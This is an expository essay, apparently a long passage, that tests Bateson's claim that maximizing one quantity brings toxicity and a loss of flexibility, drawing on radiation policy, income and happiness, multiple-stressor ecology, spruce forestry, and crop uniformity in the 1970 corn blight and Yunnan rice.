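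Supporters of hormesis point to the way cells repair themselves. In 1984 Giuliana Olivieri and colleagues gave human white blood cells a very small dose of radiation and then a large one. These cells had fewer broken chromosomes than cells that got only the large dose. The experiment shows that a small dose can prepare cells for a large one, but not that a small dose on its own prevents cancer. When David Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, they found that deaths from solid cancers rose by an estimated 52% per gray. Below 100 milligrays, the estimated slope was about twice as steep, though less certain. They had no direct records of smoking for most workers, so the exact slope is uncertain, but hormesis predicts that deaths would fall as the dose rises in this low range.

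In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, partly arguing that low doses of radiation are good for people. They proposed doubling the annual limit for workers from 5 rem (50 millisieverts) to 10 and raising the public's limit to match. The commission refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative scientific body that supported it.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the rule that operators keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The commission's 2026 proposal keeps the model and drops ALARA. The commission found no agreed threshold for cancer, and cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. In place of ALARA, the proposal would require stricter precautions as doses approach the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that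 the exposure standards "are not changing" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, Associated Press). That is true of the basic limits, but the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed within limits over several years, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public.

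The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the commission confirmed the science behind ALARA while abandoning the rule. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC's change isn't final. Comments closed on 31 August, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule.

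The commission's complaint about ALARA is oddly close to Bateson. It doesn't argue that a little radiation is good for anyone. It argues that operators have gone on reducing doses "without a reasonable stopping point", at a cost to other things. That could be right even if radiation is harmful at every dose, because effort spent on reducing it has a best amount too. But the commission's own draft analysis puts the industry's savings from the whole proposal at about $9.5 million a year, which is small for a rule it blames for sometimes great economic costs. (That figure omits some savings and benefits that the analysis describes but couldn't put a number on.)

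### Too much of a good thing

In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2011), the psychologists Adam Grant and Barry Schwartz argued that every positive trait, state or experience has costs that may outweigh its benefits at high levels, a claim almost as broad as Bateson's. Their examples include optimism, generosity and volunteering. In *The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management* (2013), Jason Pierce and Herman Aguinis proposed the same pattern as a general principle for management research. They thought it could explain why studies of conscientiousness or leadership so often disagree, since the slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on which part of the curve the study covers.

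Pierce and Aguinis count a case as "too much" when more of something stops helping, whether or not it begins to harm. They treat going past that point as undesirable either way, because the extra is at least wasted. This may be sensible advice for a manager on a budget, but it doesn't work as evidence for Bateson because it groups things whose benefits level off with things that become toxic.

Much of this literature also rests on quadratic regressions. One popular claim is that a football or basketball team can have too many star players. Data Colada, the blog where Simonsohn writes, pointed out that the evidence for this was a significant squared term. When the original researchers ran an early version of the two-lines test, the downturn held up for basketball but not clearly for football. Bartosz Gula and colleagues reexamined basketball in 2021 with more data and found no point at which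 extra talent made a team worse. Simonsohn shows that two more published inverted Us from psychology fail his test because the downturn is nowhere near significant. Others pass, including two U shapes in a paper by the psychologist Rogier Kievit. These scattered cases don't give a failure rate for the field, but they do mean that a list of published inverted Us can't establish a general principle until someone has checked each one for an actual fall.

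### Money

Bateson treated money as the apparent exception to his claim, and suggested that it too might become toxic past some point. Most research has asked where more money stops helping. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income and then flattened somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) used more than a million reports that people made during their day, and found no flattening. Well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below.

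If well-being rises linearly with the logarithm of income, each doubling of income goes with the same gain in well-being. In the equation W = a + b ln(I), where W is well-being and I is income, an extra dollar adds about b/I. That gain is half as large at $200,000 as at $100,000, but it stays positive at every income.

Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the newer data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), with Barbara Mellers as mediator. They found the flattening only among the least happy 20% of people. That group's happiness rose until an income of about $100,000 and then stayed level, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. In the middle of the range happiness rose steadily, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000. It didn't fall as income rose in any group. Killingsworth and colleagues explain that the 2010 questions couldn't distinguish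 degrees of happiness near the top of the scale, so the earlier study had actually measured unhappiness.

Later work hasn't found a peak either. Killingsworth reported in 2024 that people worth millions of dollars were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people earning over $500,000 a year. But this compares different people, and happier people may earn more. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn (2022) reported an experiment that avoided this problem by giving $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. The money made them happier than a control group, and the benefit was detectable at household incomes up to about $123,000.

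There is some evidence for a downturn. Andrew Jebb and colleagues (2018), using a worldwide Gallup survey of 1.7 million people, found that in some regions, but not all, people above a certain income rated their lives lower than people at that income. However, surveys reach few people with very high incomes. Bateson could also reply that he meant money together with the people who own it, which might include its effects on their families or on politics, and income surveys don't test that. For the owner's own happiness, though, money mostly shows diminishing returns.

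### Where excess is hard to get rid of

A likely reason for the difference between money and selenium is that a rich person can leave money in the bank. Economists call this *free disposal*. Someone who can freely discard or ignore a surplus is never worse off for having it. An animal can't get rid of excess selenium or heat once its kidneys or sweat glands have reached their limit. The best evidence that more becomes worse past some point is for quantities like these, which act on the body whether or not it has any use for them.

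The benefit of an activity can also start to fall past some point, for a related reason. Someone who volunteers for eighty hours a week has to take the time from sleep, work or friends, so the harm may come from what the extra hours displace. The same holds for anything that draws on a fixed supply. The benefit of goods that people can store, exchange or leave unused tends to level off instead. Bateson's claim therefore holds for much of physiology but is too strong if applied to everything people want.

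Even a real inverted U doesn't show that a system has lost flexibility, because the curve shows the benefit at each amount of one variable and not what else the system could still do at that amount. A person past the peak may soon recover, like the guest who overeats at a wedding. But in the hypothetical town with a limited waterworks, every new house might make the town better off until the water runs out, even as its room to change shrinks. To detect such a loss, an experimenter has to put a system under one stress, add a second, and see whether it copes less well than it would have with the second alone.

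## Does coping with one stress use up the capacity to cope with another?

Bateson made two claims about the budget of flexibility that experiments might test. The first is that adjusting to one stress leaves an organism less able to deal with another. The second is that the budget shrinks by multiplication, because each new demand rules out a fraction of the possibilities that earlier demands left. In *The Role of Somatic Change in Evolution*, he supported the first claim mainly with everyday experience. For example, people keep the sick out of bad weather, and someone who has adjusted to office life may struggle on a mountain. He expected the second claim to hold, but wrote that "so far as I know there is no evidence for it".

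Biologists have since run thousands of experiments with two or more stresses, mostly to learn the combined effects of pollution, warming and other human pressures. If Bateson was right, a fish already coping with heat should die of salt more easily than one that faces only salt, even if the heat does no visible harm. He also held that the budget matters only to an organism close to its limits, so the effect should be slight when both stresses are mild.

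### Adding or multiplying

Suppose that heat alone kills 30 fish out of 100 and salt alone kills 40. Ecologists usually call the joint effect *additive* if 70 die under both, *synergistic* if more die, say 85, and *antagonistic* if fewer die, say 50. They are comparing the result with a *null model*, a rule for what to expect when the stresses act independently. Adding is the most common rule, but it is an odd one for deaths because it can predict more deaths than there are fish, such as 130 out of 100 when the two stresses alone kill 60 and 70.

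Another rule is to multiply the chances of survival. Since 70% survive heat and 60% survive salt, 42% should survive both, so 58 of 100 fish should die. If 64 die, the result is antagonistic by the first rule and synergistic by the second.

Madge Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hypothesis-Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* that the right rule depends on which fish are sensitive to which stressor. Adding is correct if no fish would die of both heat and salt, and multiplying is correct if the two sensitivities are unrelated. If every fish that is sensitive to heat is also sensitive to salt, only 40 die, the same number as from salt alone.

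In none of these cases has heat changed how well any fish copes with salt. If between 58 and 70 fish die, the heat may have weakened the survivors, or different fish may just tend to be sensitive to each stress. If more than 70 die, differences between fish can't account for all the deaths. If fewer than 40 die, one stress must have protected some fish from the other.

A "multiplicative" result in ecology, with exactly 58 deaths, therefore does not support Bateson's multiplicative budget. Ecologists multiply survival rates across a population, whereas Bateson multiplied the fractions of living states still open to one animal. An animal that has lost three quarters of its states is still alive, so counting deaths can show that some animals ran out of flexibility, but not whether their flexibility shrank by multiplication or by subtraction before they died.

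### What the experiments found

The best-known review, Crain, Kroeker and Halpern's *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (2008), classified the combined effects of stresses in 171 experiments as additive in 26%, synergistic in 36% and antagonistic in 38%. Adding a third stress doubled the number of synergistic results, roughly as expected if organisms were using up their capacity to adjust. The overall effect was synergistic for single populations and antagonistic for whole communities. The population results are better evidence here, because a community that loses its sensitive species to one stress may withstand the next one better even if no individual organism copes better.

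These shares are uncertain, though. According to Madge Pimentel and colleagues, about a third of the studies in the review log-transformed their data, which tests the multiplying rule, but discussed the results as if they had tested the adding rule. Many experiments were also too small. Burgess, Jackson and Murrell (2022), in *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions*, calculate that an experiment with four replicates per treatment can detect a departure from addition only if it is at least about two standard deviations. They suspect that most experiments need 20 replicates or more. Many results labelled "additive" may therefore be interactions that the experiment was too small to detect. *Classifying ecosystem stressor interactions* (2021) covers 545 interactions in fresh water, most of which looked additive individually but antagonistic when pooled.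 Simulations showed that measurement error could produce both patterns even where synergies were common.

In *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, Dey and Koops (2021) took 121 survival experiments from two earlier reviews, including Crain's, and compared each with five null models instead of relying on one. Mortality fell within the range of the five predictions in 54% of the experiments, above it in 24%, and below it in 22%. The lowest prediction is always the mortality from the harsher stress alone, so in that 22%, adding a second stress apparently saved lives. Some of the results above and below the range will be noise. Dey and Koops had also left out 49 experiments in which one of the supposed stresses improved survival on its own, as would happen with hormesis.

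On average, the results tend to support Bateson's argument. Mortality averaged about 10 percentage points higher than the multiplying rule predicted, but the standard deviation was 31 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair of stresses. Cedergreen, Pedersen and Fredensborg (2023), in *Quantifying synergistic interactions*, applied the same rule to 1,064 combinations of a chemical and a parasite in arthropods, the group that includes insects and crustaceans. Synergy was more common than either antagonism or no interaction.

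The evidence on whether this happens mainly near the limits is mixed. In the mathematical models in *Interactive effects of multiple stressors vary with consumer interactions*, strong stresses always produced synergies, while weak ones more often produced additive or antagonistic effects. But Cedergreen and colleagues found more synergy in experiments where the stresses had weak effects on their own. This may be partly arithmetic, because if each stress alone kills 80%, the multiplying rule already predicts 96% deaths, which leaves little room for a synergy to show. They also found more synergy where over 10% of the untreated animals died. Those animals may already have been near their limits, or the experiments may have been poor.

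### One capacity for every stress

The clearest sign that coping with one stress can reduce the capacity to cope with another comes from *Predicting the synergy of multiple stress effects* (Liess, Foit and colleagues, 2016). It collects 23 comparisons of aquatic animals exposed to a pesticide or a metal, with and without a further stress such as hunger, competition or the scent of a predator. The extra stress cut the dose needed to kill half the animals by a factor of up to 10, and the dose needed to kill a tenth by a factor of up to 100. Even a stress that caused no measurable deaths by itself could make the animals considerably more sensitive to the pesticide or metal.

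Liess and colleagues explain this with a model in which each animal has a single capacity for stress, somewhere between 0 and 1, with most animals near the middle. They use the share of animals each stress kills alone to put both stresses on the same scale, then add them. An animal dies if the total exceeds its capacity. With the spread of capacities assumed in their illustration, stresses of 0.20 and 0.25 kill about 5% and 10% of the animals separately, but the combined stress of 0.45 kills about 40%.

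This is the kind of budget Bateson had in mind, except that it works by subtraction. Deaths rise steeply because the combined stress reaches the middle of the scale, where most animals' capacities lie. So synergy in deaths doesn't require a multiplicative budget. The model also treats all stress as interchangeable, which Bateson denied when he contrasted flexibility with calories and dollars.

The model explained 38% to 49% of the variation in the data, but Liess and colleagues had fitted the spread of capacities to the same data. They had also left out stresses that don't make an animal spend extra resources, which favours any budget theory. In *Predicting the Combined Effects of Multiple Stressors and Stress Adaptation*, the model did better than two older ones for a freshwater crustacean exposed to two pesticides and warmer water. Across their 121 experiments, Dey and Koops found it the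 least biased of the five models but the least precise. Some of its predictions were more than 90 percentage points too high, and others were more than 90 points too low.

### When one stress helps with another

Most of these experiments apply both stresses at once, whereas Bateson's man at altitude first adjusts to thin air and then meets some other emergency. *Studying interactions among anthropogenic stressors in freshwater ecosystems* (Orr, Macaulay and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 2,396 freshwater experiments, of which only 11% applied stresses one after another and 7% measured recovery.

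When biologists apply stresses in sequence, they sometimes find *cross-tolerance*, in which exposure to one stress makes an organism more resistant to a different one. *Protective multi-stressor interactions in the Anthropocene* (Rodgers, Baldanzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews examples from bacteria to mammals. Channel catfish that spent a week in water low in oxygen could then tolerate more heat, because their hearts and blood vessels had changed. *Heat exposure improves acute copper tolerance in the intertidal copepod Tigriopus californicus* (Coleman and Edmands, 2026) reports that exposure to heat helped a tiny tide-pool crustacean withstand acute copper exposure.

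The effect of one stress on tolerance of another depends greatly on how strong the first is. Tidepool sculpins are small fish that live with sudden changes in temperature and salt. Warming the water by 10 °C didn't affect their later salt tolerance, while 12 °C improved it and 15 °C reduced it. The benefit took between 8 and 48 hours of recovery to develop. The order of the stresses can matter too. Salt makes some water beetles more resistant to drying out, but drying doesn't make them more resistant to salt.

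Bateson's argument from sets allows two demands to overlap so completely that meeting the second uses up no more flexibility. But the warmed sculpins ended up even hardier than fish that had faced no stress, probably because the heat gave them a head start. An unstressed sculpin could presumably reach the same protected state, but not quickly enough once the salt arrives. The argument from sets does not include this effect of timing.

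Animals that cope with a second stress may still do worse in other ways. Rodgers and colleagues cite zebrafish that coped with heat and copper but had fewer and smaller offspring, and flour beetles that resisted starvation better after a cold spell but were less likely to mate. These cases fit Bateson's hypothesis, but it becomes very hard to refute if any loss in any later generation may count as evidence for it. In people, training in the heat may help with low oxygen, but *Supporting physiological resilience to climate change* calls the evidence ambiguous.

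Biologists have also tested whether flexibility itself is a disadvantage. *Phenotypic plasticity* is the ability of one genotype to develop differently in different conditions, as when tadpoles grow deeper tails in ponds with predators. Biologists raise related animals in two environments and compare families that develop the same trait in one of them. If the more plastic families survive or reproduce less well there, the ability itself is a disadvantage. Josh Van Buskirk and Ulrich Steiner pooled 27 such studies in *The fitness costs of developmental canalization and plasticity* (2009). The disadvantages were generally small, and inflexible families were about as likely to have one as plastic families.

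This evidence concerns what an organism loses by having flexibility, while Bateson's budget concerns what it loses by using that flexibility. The evidence therefore doesn't show that flexibility has almost no drawbacks, though it is sometimes taken to. The ability to grow a deep tail may barely reduce a tadpole's fitness, yet the tadpole may still be stuck with the tail once it has grown. Natural selection may also have removed the genotypes in which plasticity greatly reduced fitness.

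### Wear and tear in people

In 1993 the neuroscientist Bruce McEwen and the psychologist Eliot Stellar introduced the term *allostatic load* for the wear that repeated or prolonged adjustment causes in the body. Higher blood pressure helps a person through an emergency but damages the arteries if it lasts for years.

Teresa Seeman and colleagues turned the idea into a score in 1997. They took ten measurements from people in their seventies, including blood pressure, waist-to-hip ratio, cholesterol, long-term blood sugar and several stress hormones, and gave one point for each that fell in the riskiest quarter of the group. In 2001 they reported that people with higher scores were more likely to die over the next seven years and declined more in physical and mental ability. In *Allostatic Load and Mortality* (2022), Haley Parker and colleagues pooled 17 studies and found that high allostatic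 load was associated with a 22% higher risk of death.

These results show that the score predicts poor health, but they don't show that past adjustment caused it. High blood pressure and blood sugar are dangerous whether they come from years of strain, diet or genes. The score also doesn't measure how a person responds to a new stress.

The psychologist Sheldon Cohen and colleagues came closer to that in 1991, when they put cold viruses into the noses of 394 healthy volunteers who had answered questions about their stress. About 27% of the least stressed caught a cold, against 47% of the most stressed. The researchers couldn't assign stress at random, so other differences between the volunteers may explain part of the gap, but everyone compared had received a virus.

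The evidence therefore supports Bateson's first claim as a tendency, with an important exception for mild stresses that leave time to recover. His second claim has about as little evidence behind it as it did in 1963. To test it, someone would have to measure how far an animal can still adjust after one, two and three demands, instead of counting deaths.

Nearly all of this research is about stress rather than maximizing, but Bateson made one prediction that connects them. He expected new breeds of animals and plants to be delicate because they would already be adjusting to many recent genetic changes. In *Trade-off between growth and immune function* (2011), Peter van der Most and colleagues examined selection experiments on poultry. Breeding birds for faster growth weakened their immune systems, while breeding for stronger immunity had no consistent effect on growth. The result fits Bateson's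 prediction, but it could also have a simpler explanation, since food that a chicken turns into muscle isn't available for fighting disease.

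## What happened when forests and crops were managed for yield alone?

In the late eighteenth century, German foresters began managing whole landscapes for timber, much as a chicken breeder selects for one trait. Their spruce plantations have become a standard warning about maximizing a single quantity. If Bateson was right, a forest managed only for timber should become less able to cope with anything else, and eventually worse at producing timber too.

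Even if that happened, how well it supports Bateson depends on the reason. The foresters' goal may have been too narrow, since the forest also gave villagers fodder and fertilizer. Their goal may have been reasonable but their idea of how trees grow too simple. Or the harm may have come from making every stand alike, so that whatever killed one tree could kill its neighbours. If a forester with better knowledge could have gone on maximizing timber safely, the case is weaker evidence for Bateson than it looks.

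### Counting a forest

German rulers sold a lot of wood, and their treasuries wanted to know how much they could cut each year without running out. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott draws on the historian Henry Lowood to describe how foresters in Prussia and Saxony worked this out. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants across a measured sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and they hammered a matching nail into every tree. They then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held.

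Foresters then measured a few trees of each size and calculated the volume of a *standard tree* for that class, using the geometry of cones. With n for the number of trees of each class in the plot and v for the volume of its standard tree, they could estimate the timber in the whole forest:

forest volume = (forest area ÷ plot area) × (n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + n₄v₄ + n₅v₅)

To plan ahead, they also needed to know how fast the trees grew. *Yield tables* listed how much timber a hectare should hold at each age on a given quality of soil. Suppose a table gives 300 cubic metres at 60 years, 480 at 80 and 560 at 100. Dividing by age gives an average growth of 5, 6 and 5.6 cubic metres a year, so a forester who wants the most wood per year fells at about 80. He can then divide 800 hectares into 80 blocks of 10 hectares, each a year apart in age, and fell and replant the oldest each year, which in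 theory yields 4,800 cubic metres a year forever.

A wood with many species and trees of every age doesn't fit this scheme because it has no single age to look up in the table. Foresters therefore cleared such woods and planted spruce or pine in rows, with one species and one age to a block. The tables then became more accurate because foresters had changed the forest to fit them.

The foresters gained what Scott calls *legibility*, the simplification that lets officials count a thing and govern it from a distance. But the maps and tables officials used left out the soil, the fungi, the insects and most of what villagers did in the woods. Scott argues that these omissions became harmful once foresters rebuilt the forest to match the tables. The first planted generation grew very well, partly on soil that the old mixed forest had built up, but later generations did worse. Scott quotes the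 forester Richard Plochmann, who in 1968 put the loss at 20 to 30% after two or three generations of pure spruce.

Scott treats the story as a parable for his later chapters on planned cities and collective farms, and he accepts that simplification raised timber production for a long time. His account still holds only if the decline was real and the planting caused it.

### Did the later crops grow worse?

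Declining forest growth first drew serious attention in Saxony, where Wiedemann (1925), in *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen*, reported to the finance ministry on poor growth in the state's spruce forests at low and middle altitudes. Researchers blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive forestry in general. But Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, attributes much of the problem to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's review *Evidence of productivity changes*, later investigations did not confirm an extensive decline in Germany.

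Scott also says that Germans coined the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, for the worst cases. The word is better known from the early 1980s, when many Germans feared that air pollution would soon kill their forests. Kandler (1994), in *Vierzehn Jahre Waldschadensdiskussion*, concluded that those predictions had not come true and that forest growth had not generally declined. The 1980s scare is poor evidence about the effects of planting successive generations of spruce.

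Measurements from other countries show that later rotations of a single species can do much worse, about the same, or better:

| Plantation | Change in later rotations | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiata pine, South Australia | About 30% less in the second, later reversed | Burning, loss of organic matter, weeds |
| Chinese fir, subtropical China | About 10% less in the second, up to a further 40% less in the third | Removal of whole trees, burning, erosion |
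| Patula pine, Swaziland, most of the forest | Little change in the second, about 11% more in the third | Branches and needles left on the ground |
| Patula pine, Swaziland, phosphate-poor soils | Less in the second, no further fall in the third | Poor soil |

The Swaziland plots are the most informative, because Evans measured three rotations on the same ground from 1968. The managers grew one species over about 62,000 hectares, felled it in large blocks every 15 to 17 years, and didn't fertilize or thin the plots. If growing a single species for volume were enough to exhaust the land, the decline should have appeared there, especially since the third rotation grew through a severe drought. But some of the third-rotation trees were probably genetically better than those in the second, which could hide a small decline, and three short rotations cover less time than one rotation of German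 spruce.

In China, by contrast, people took the bark, the foliage and sometimes the roots along with the trunk, and burned what was left. Two Chinese researchers quoted by FAO blamed the resulting loss of nutrients and soil, not the fir itself. In South Australia, managers stopped the losses by keeping organic matter on the site and controlling weeds. With better planting stock as well, later crops outgrew the first. The managers still wanted as much timber as possible, but they had previously lacked knowledge of how the harvest affected the soil.

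These reviews are somewhat favourable to plantations. The researcher who ran the Swaziland research also wrote the FAO review. He notes that few foresters keep records from one rotation to the next and that the older studies may overstate decline, because researchers went where foresters had complained.

Rising forest growth in Europe doesn't settle whether the soil has been damaged either, because a warmer climate could conceal some of the damage. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (2014), Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues found that spruce and beech stands on Central Europe's oldest experimental plots were adding volume 10 to 30% faster than in 1960. They attributed this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons. Pretzsch and del Río likewise attribute the changes to climate and to pollutants falling on the forest, rather than to how foresters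 treat the trees.

### What the villagers lost

The damage to other uses of the forest is easier to establish. In *Woodlands*, the historian Bernd-Stefan Grewe (2011) explains that farmers had grazed cattle in the woods, fattened pigs on acorns and beech mast, and gathered leaves to fertilize their fields. Foresters tried to exclude these users from the late eighteenth century, and poor people who couldn't afford to buy fodder or coal often broke the law to get them. The extra income from timber went to the treasury and did not replace the fodder villagers lost. Here the damage clearly came from pursuing a single objective, because the foresters knew about the other uses and wanted to end them.

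Grewe judges the foresters more favourably by their own goals. State forestry remained very successful commercially, and uniform stands helped to make timber production sustainable. In a block of even-aged trees, an inspector could see at once if someone was cutting too much, whereas villagers could strip a mixed wood for decades before anyone noticed. Historians disagree about how urgent this was. *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany* (Kuester 2013) describes a debate since the 1980s over whether Germany really ran short of wood or people only feared that it would. People had already removed nutrients from the old woods by raking up litter, and FAO counts the end of that practice among the reasons why European forests now grow faster.

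Foresters argued about uniformity from early on. Heinrich Cotta, who founded Saxony's forestry school and helped to invent the yield table, wrote in 1828 that mixed stands grew more vigorously and suffered less from storms and insects. Karl Gayer, a professor of silviculture in Munich who published *Der gemischte Wald* ("The Mixed Forest") in 1886, wanted foresters to regenerate woods in small groups of different species and ages. According to Windisch's *Mischwald und Klimaänderung*, Gayer held that such woods made the site more productive, gave excellent timber and were economically better than pure stands. Bavaria's present forest law rests largely on his ideas.

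Gayer thought the prevailing method was a bad way to produce timber, but he didn't ask foresters to care less about timber. The Swedish soil scientist Henrik Hesselman took the same view in the 1920s. He criticized pure conifer stands for weakening the soil and called for more "rational" forestry, by which he meant forestry better suited to each site.

Gayer didn't have the measurements to prove his case. According to *Karl Gayer und sein Lebenswerk*, his 170-page book contains almost no numbers. Foresters who evaluated their long-term plots in the twentieth century found that on many sites pure spruce or Douglas fir produced far more wood than any mixture. Wiedemann, who had reported on the failing spruce in Saxony, was among those who reached this conclusion.

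### Spruce and the bark beetle

Average growth is a poor predictor of how a forest fares in a very bad year. In 2018 Central Europe had the first of several hot, dry summers. Spruce has shallow roots, and when it lacks water it makes less of the resin that drowns beetles boring into its bark. The spruce bark beetle first breeds in weakened or fallen trees, but in large enough numbers it can overwhelm healthy ones. A warm summer gives it time for an extra generation. In a large stand of mature spruce, every neighbouring tree is a suitable host.

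Frank Thonfeld and colleagues (2022) estimated from satellite images that Germany lost tree cover on about 501,000 hectares, nearly 5% of its forest, between January 2018 and April 2021. Friederike and Jörg von Beyme were among the forest owners affected. In 2002 they had bought almost 500 hectares of forest in eastern Germany, planning to sell its tall spruce. A shady hillside there became a bare slope covered in brambles within four years, according to a *Science* report reproduced in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022).

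In 2012, spruce covered 25% of Germany's forest area but held 33% of its timber, according to *Quo vadis spruce* from the national forest inventory (Bundeswaldinventur), and it supplied about half of the country's harvested wood. By 2022 the volume of standing spruce had fallen 17%, to just over a billion cubic metres, while pine had gained 24 million. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports a forecast that spruce will remain plentiful until 2035 but that stocks and supply will have halved by 2050. Beetle damage accounts for only part of the 17% decline, because Germany had also been deliberately replacing spruce on unsuitable sites since the great storms of the early 1990s.

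This comes closer to what Bateson feared than the disputed decline in Saxony does. Spruce gave high yields for generations while the forest became more exposed to one insect and one kind of weather, and the yield tables did not show this. But many of the dead trees stood on low, warm ground where spruce doesn't grow naturally, so the choice of site was again part of the problem. The climate had also changed in a way that nineteenth-century foresters could not have included in their tables. Spruce also forms nearly pure forests naturally high in the mountains, and beetles have killed large areas of those too. The drought damaged native beech as well.

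Mixing tree species helps more reliably against insects than against drought. Hervé Jactel and Eckehard Brockerhoff pooled 119 studies in 2007 and found that insects that feed on only a few kinds of tree generally did less damage in mixed forests, while results for insects with broad diets varied. The bark beetle is a specialist, so mixing should help against it. Charlotte Grossiord and colleagues (2014) looked for signs of drought stress in the wood of trees across five types of European forest and found that mixed stands fared better in some types but not in others.

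### Can a mixture beat the best single species?

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose which trees to plant where. The largest is BEF-China, in the hills of Jiangxi province. Yuanyuan Huang and colleagues (2018) reported on more than 150,000 trees there, in plots of 1 to 16 species. After eight years, the plots with 16 species held more than twice as much carbon as the average plot with one. This supports the view that diverse forests are more productive.

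Foresters who want timber, however, plant the best species they can find, not an average one. Huang and colleagues also grew two species that Chinese foresters plant commercially, and on their own these held about as much carbon as the 16-species mixtures. In 2023, Emily Warner and colleagues pooled experiments on young planted forests and found something similar. Mixtures held 70% more carbon above ground than the average single species. They held 25% more than the best single species in each experiment, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

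Much of the disagreement about monocultures comes from whether mixtures are compared with the average monoculture or the best one. A mixture that outperforms the average monoculture is a better choice than a single species picked at random, which matters if nobody knows which species will do best over the next eighty years. A forester who does know can match the mixture by planting that species alone. Most of these experiments are also too young to show what happens after a severe drought or in a second rotation. One of the two commercial trees in BEF-China is Chinese fir, the species with the worst reported declines.

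### The corn blight of 1970

Crops show results sooner than trees because farmers replant every year. Farmers can grow one crop on the same land for a very long time. Researchers at Rothamsted in England have grown wheat on Broadbalk field since 1843, and Evans notes that the unfertilized plots still gave low but stable yields after 150 years. Disease is a greater danger than repeated planting on the same land.

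In 1962 the British plant breeder Norman Simmonds published a review of variability in crops, which Bateson cited. Farmers had traditionally grown mixed local populations, which breeders were replacing with uniform varieties. Simmonds distinguished a crop's *adaptation*, how well it does in present conditions, from its *adaptability*, its capacity to change when conditions do. He warned that breeding for adaptation could use up adaptability, and proposed that breeders keep large, varied populations growing as a reserve. His idea of adaptability is close to Bateson's flexibility, but it concerns the variety within a population rather than the states open to one organism.

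Hybrid corn in the United States soon became an example. Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines, and they have to stop the line that bears the seed from pollinating itself. For decades they hired crews to pull off its tassels by hand. In the 1950s breeders began using a line from Texas whose pollen was sterile. The plant inherits this sterility through its *cytoplasm*, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which comes only from the mother. Companies that used Texas cytoplasm no longer needed the crews, and by 1970 about 85% of American corn contained it.

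Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that such corn was unusually susceptible to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease. American breeders saw no sign of this at home and assumed the problem was confined to the Philippines. In the warm, wet summer of 1970, a new strain of the fungus spread north from Florida. It makes a toxin that damages mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. The corn's mitochondria were vulnerable because of the same protein linked to its sterile pollen. The United States lost about 15% of its corn, worth roughly $1 billion, and some southern farmers lost more than half of theirs.

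Companies adopted the Texas cytoplasm because it made seed cheaper to produce. It didn't raise yields, so this is only indirectly a case of maximizing yield. The companies also had too simple a picture of variety. Farmers were growing many hybrids with different nuclear genes, so the crop would have looked diverse to anyone who counted hybrids. But the uniform cytoplasm was the main reason the disease became a national disaster. If only a tenth of the crop had carried it, the strain could have ruined no more than that tenth.

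The damage didn't last. The average yield fell from about 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970, then returned to 88 in 1971, helped by drier weather. Companies had kept older lines with normal cytoplasm, as Simmonds advised, so they could multiply them in winter nurseries and go back to pulling tassels. They could also recover quickly because corn takes one summer to grow, while eighty-year-old spruce takes decades to replace.

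### Rice in Yunnan

The best-known attempt to reduce uniformity without giving up yield was in Yunnan, in south-western China. Farmers there grew a tall glutinous rice that fetched a high price but suffered badly from blast, a fungal disease. They also grew modern hybrids that resisted the local strains of the fungus better. Youyong Zhu and colleagues (2000) persuaded farmers to plant single rows of the glutinous rice between groups of four rows of hybrid. The trial covered 812 hectares in five townships in 1998 and 3,342 hectares in ten townships in 1999. For comparison, the researchers also grew each kind on its own in small plots.

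Blast was 94% less severe on the glutinous rice in the mixtures than on the same rice grown alone, and the rice yielded 89% more after adjusting for the smaller number of plants. The hybrids yielded nearly as much as they did when grown alone. Growing the same amounts of both in separate fields would have taken 1.18 hectares for every hectare of mixture. By the end of the trial, farmers had stopped spraying against blast.

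Mixing the varieties probably protected the glutinous rice in several ways. Spores had further to travel from one glutinous plant to the next, and the hybrids in between caught many of them. The glutinous rice was also taller than the hybrids, so its leaves dried faster. The researchers didn't assign whole townships to mixture or monoculture at random, so the comparison rests on the small plots. Because mixed fields surrounded these plots, they may have received fewer spores than they would have in an ordinary landscape of glutinous rice. If so, the trial understates the benefit of mixing.

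The farmers in Yunnan cared about yield and money as much as before, and they got more of both by changing how they arranged the plants. This suggests that uniformity was the problem, at least for a crop that disease was already holding back. The gain is smaller where disease is less of a problem. Emily Reiss and Laurie Drinkwater (2018) pooled 91 studies of fields that mixed varieties of one crop, and found that yields were on average only 2.2% higher than when the same varieties were grown separately.

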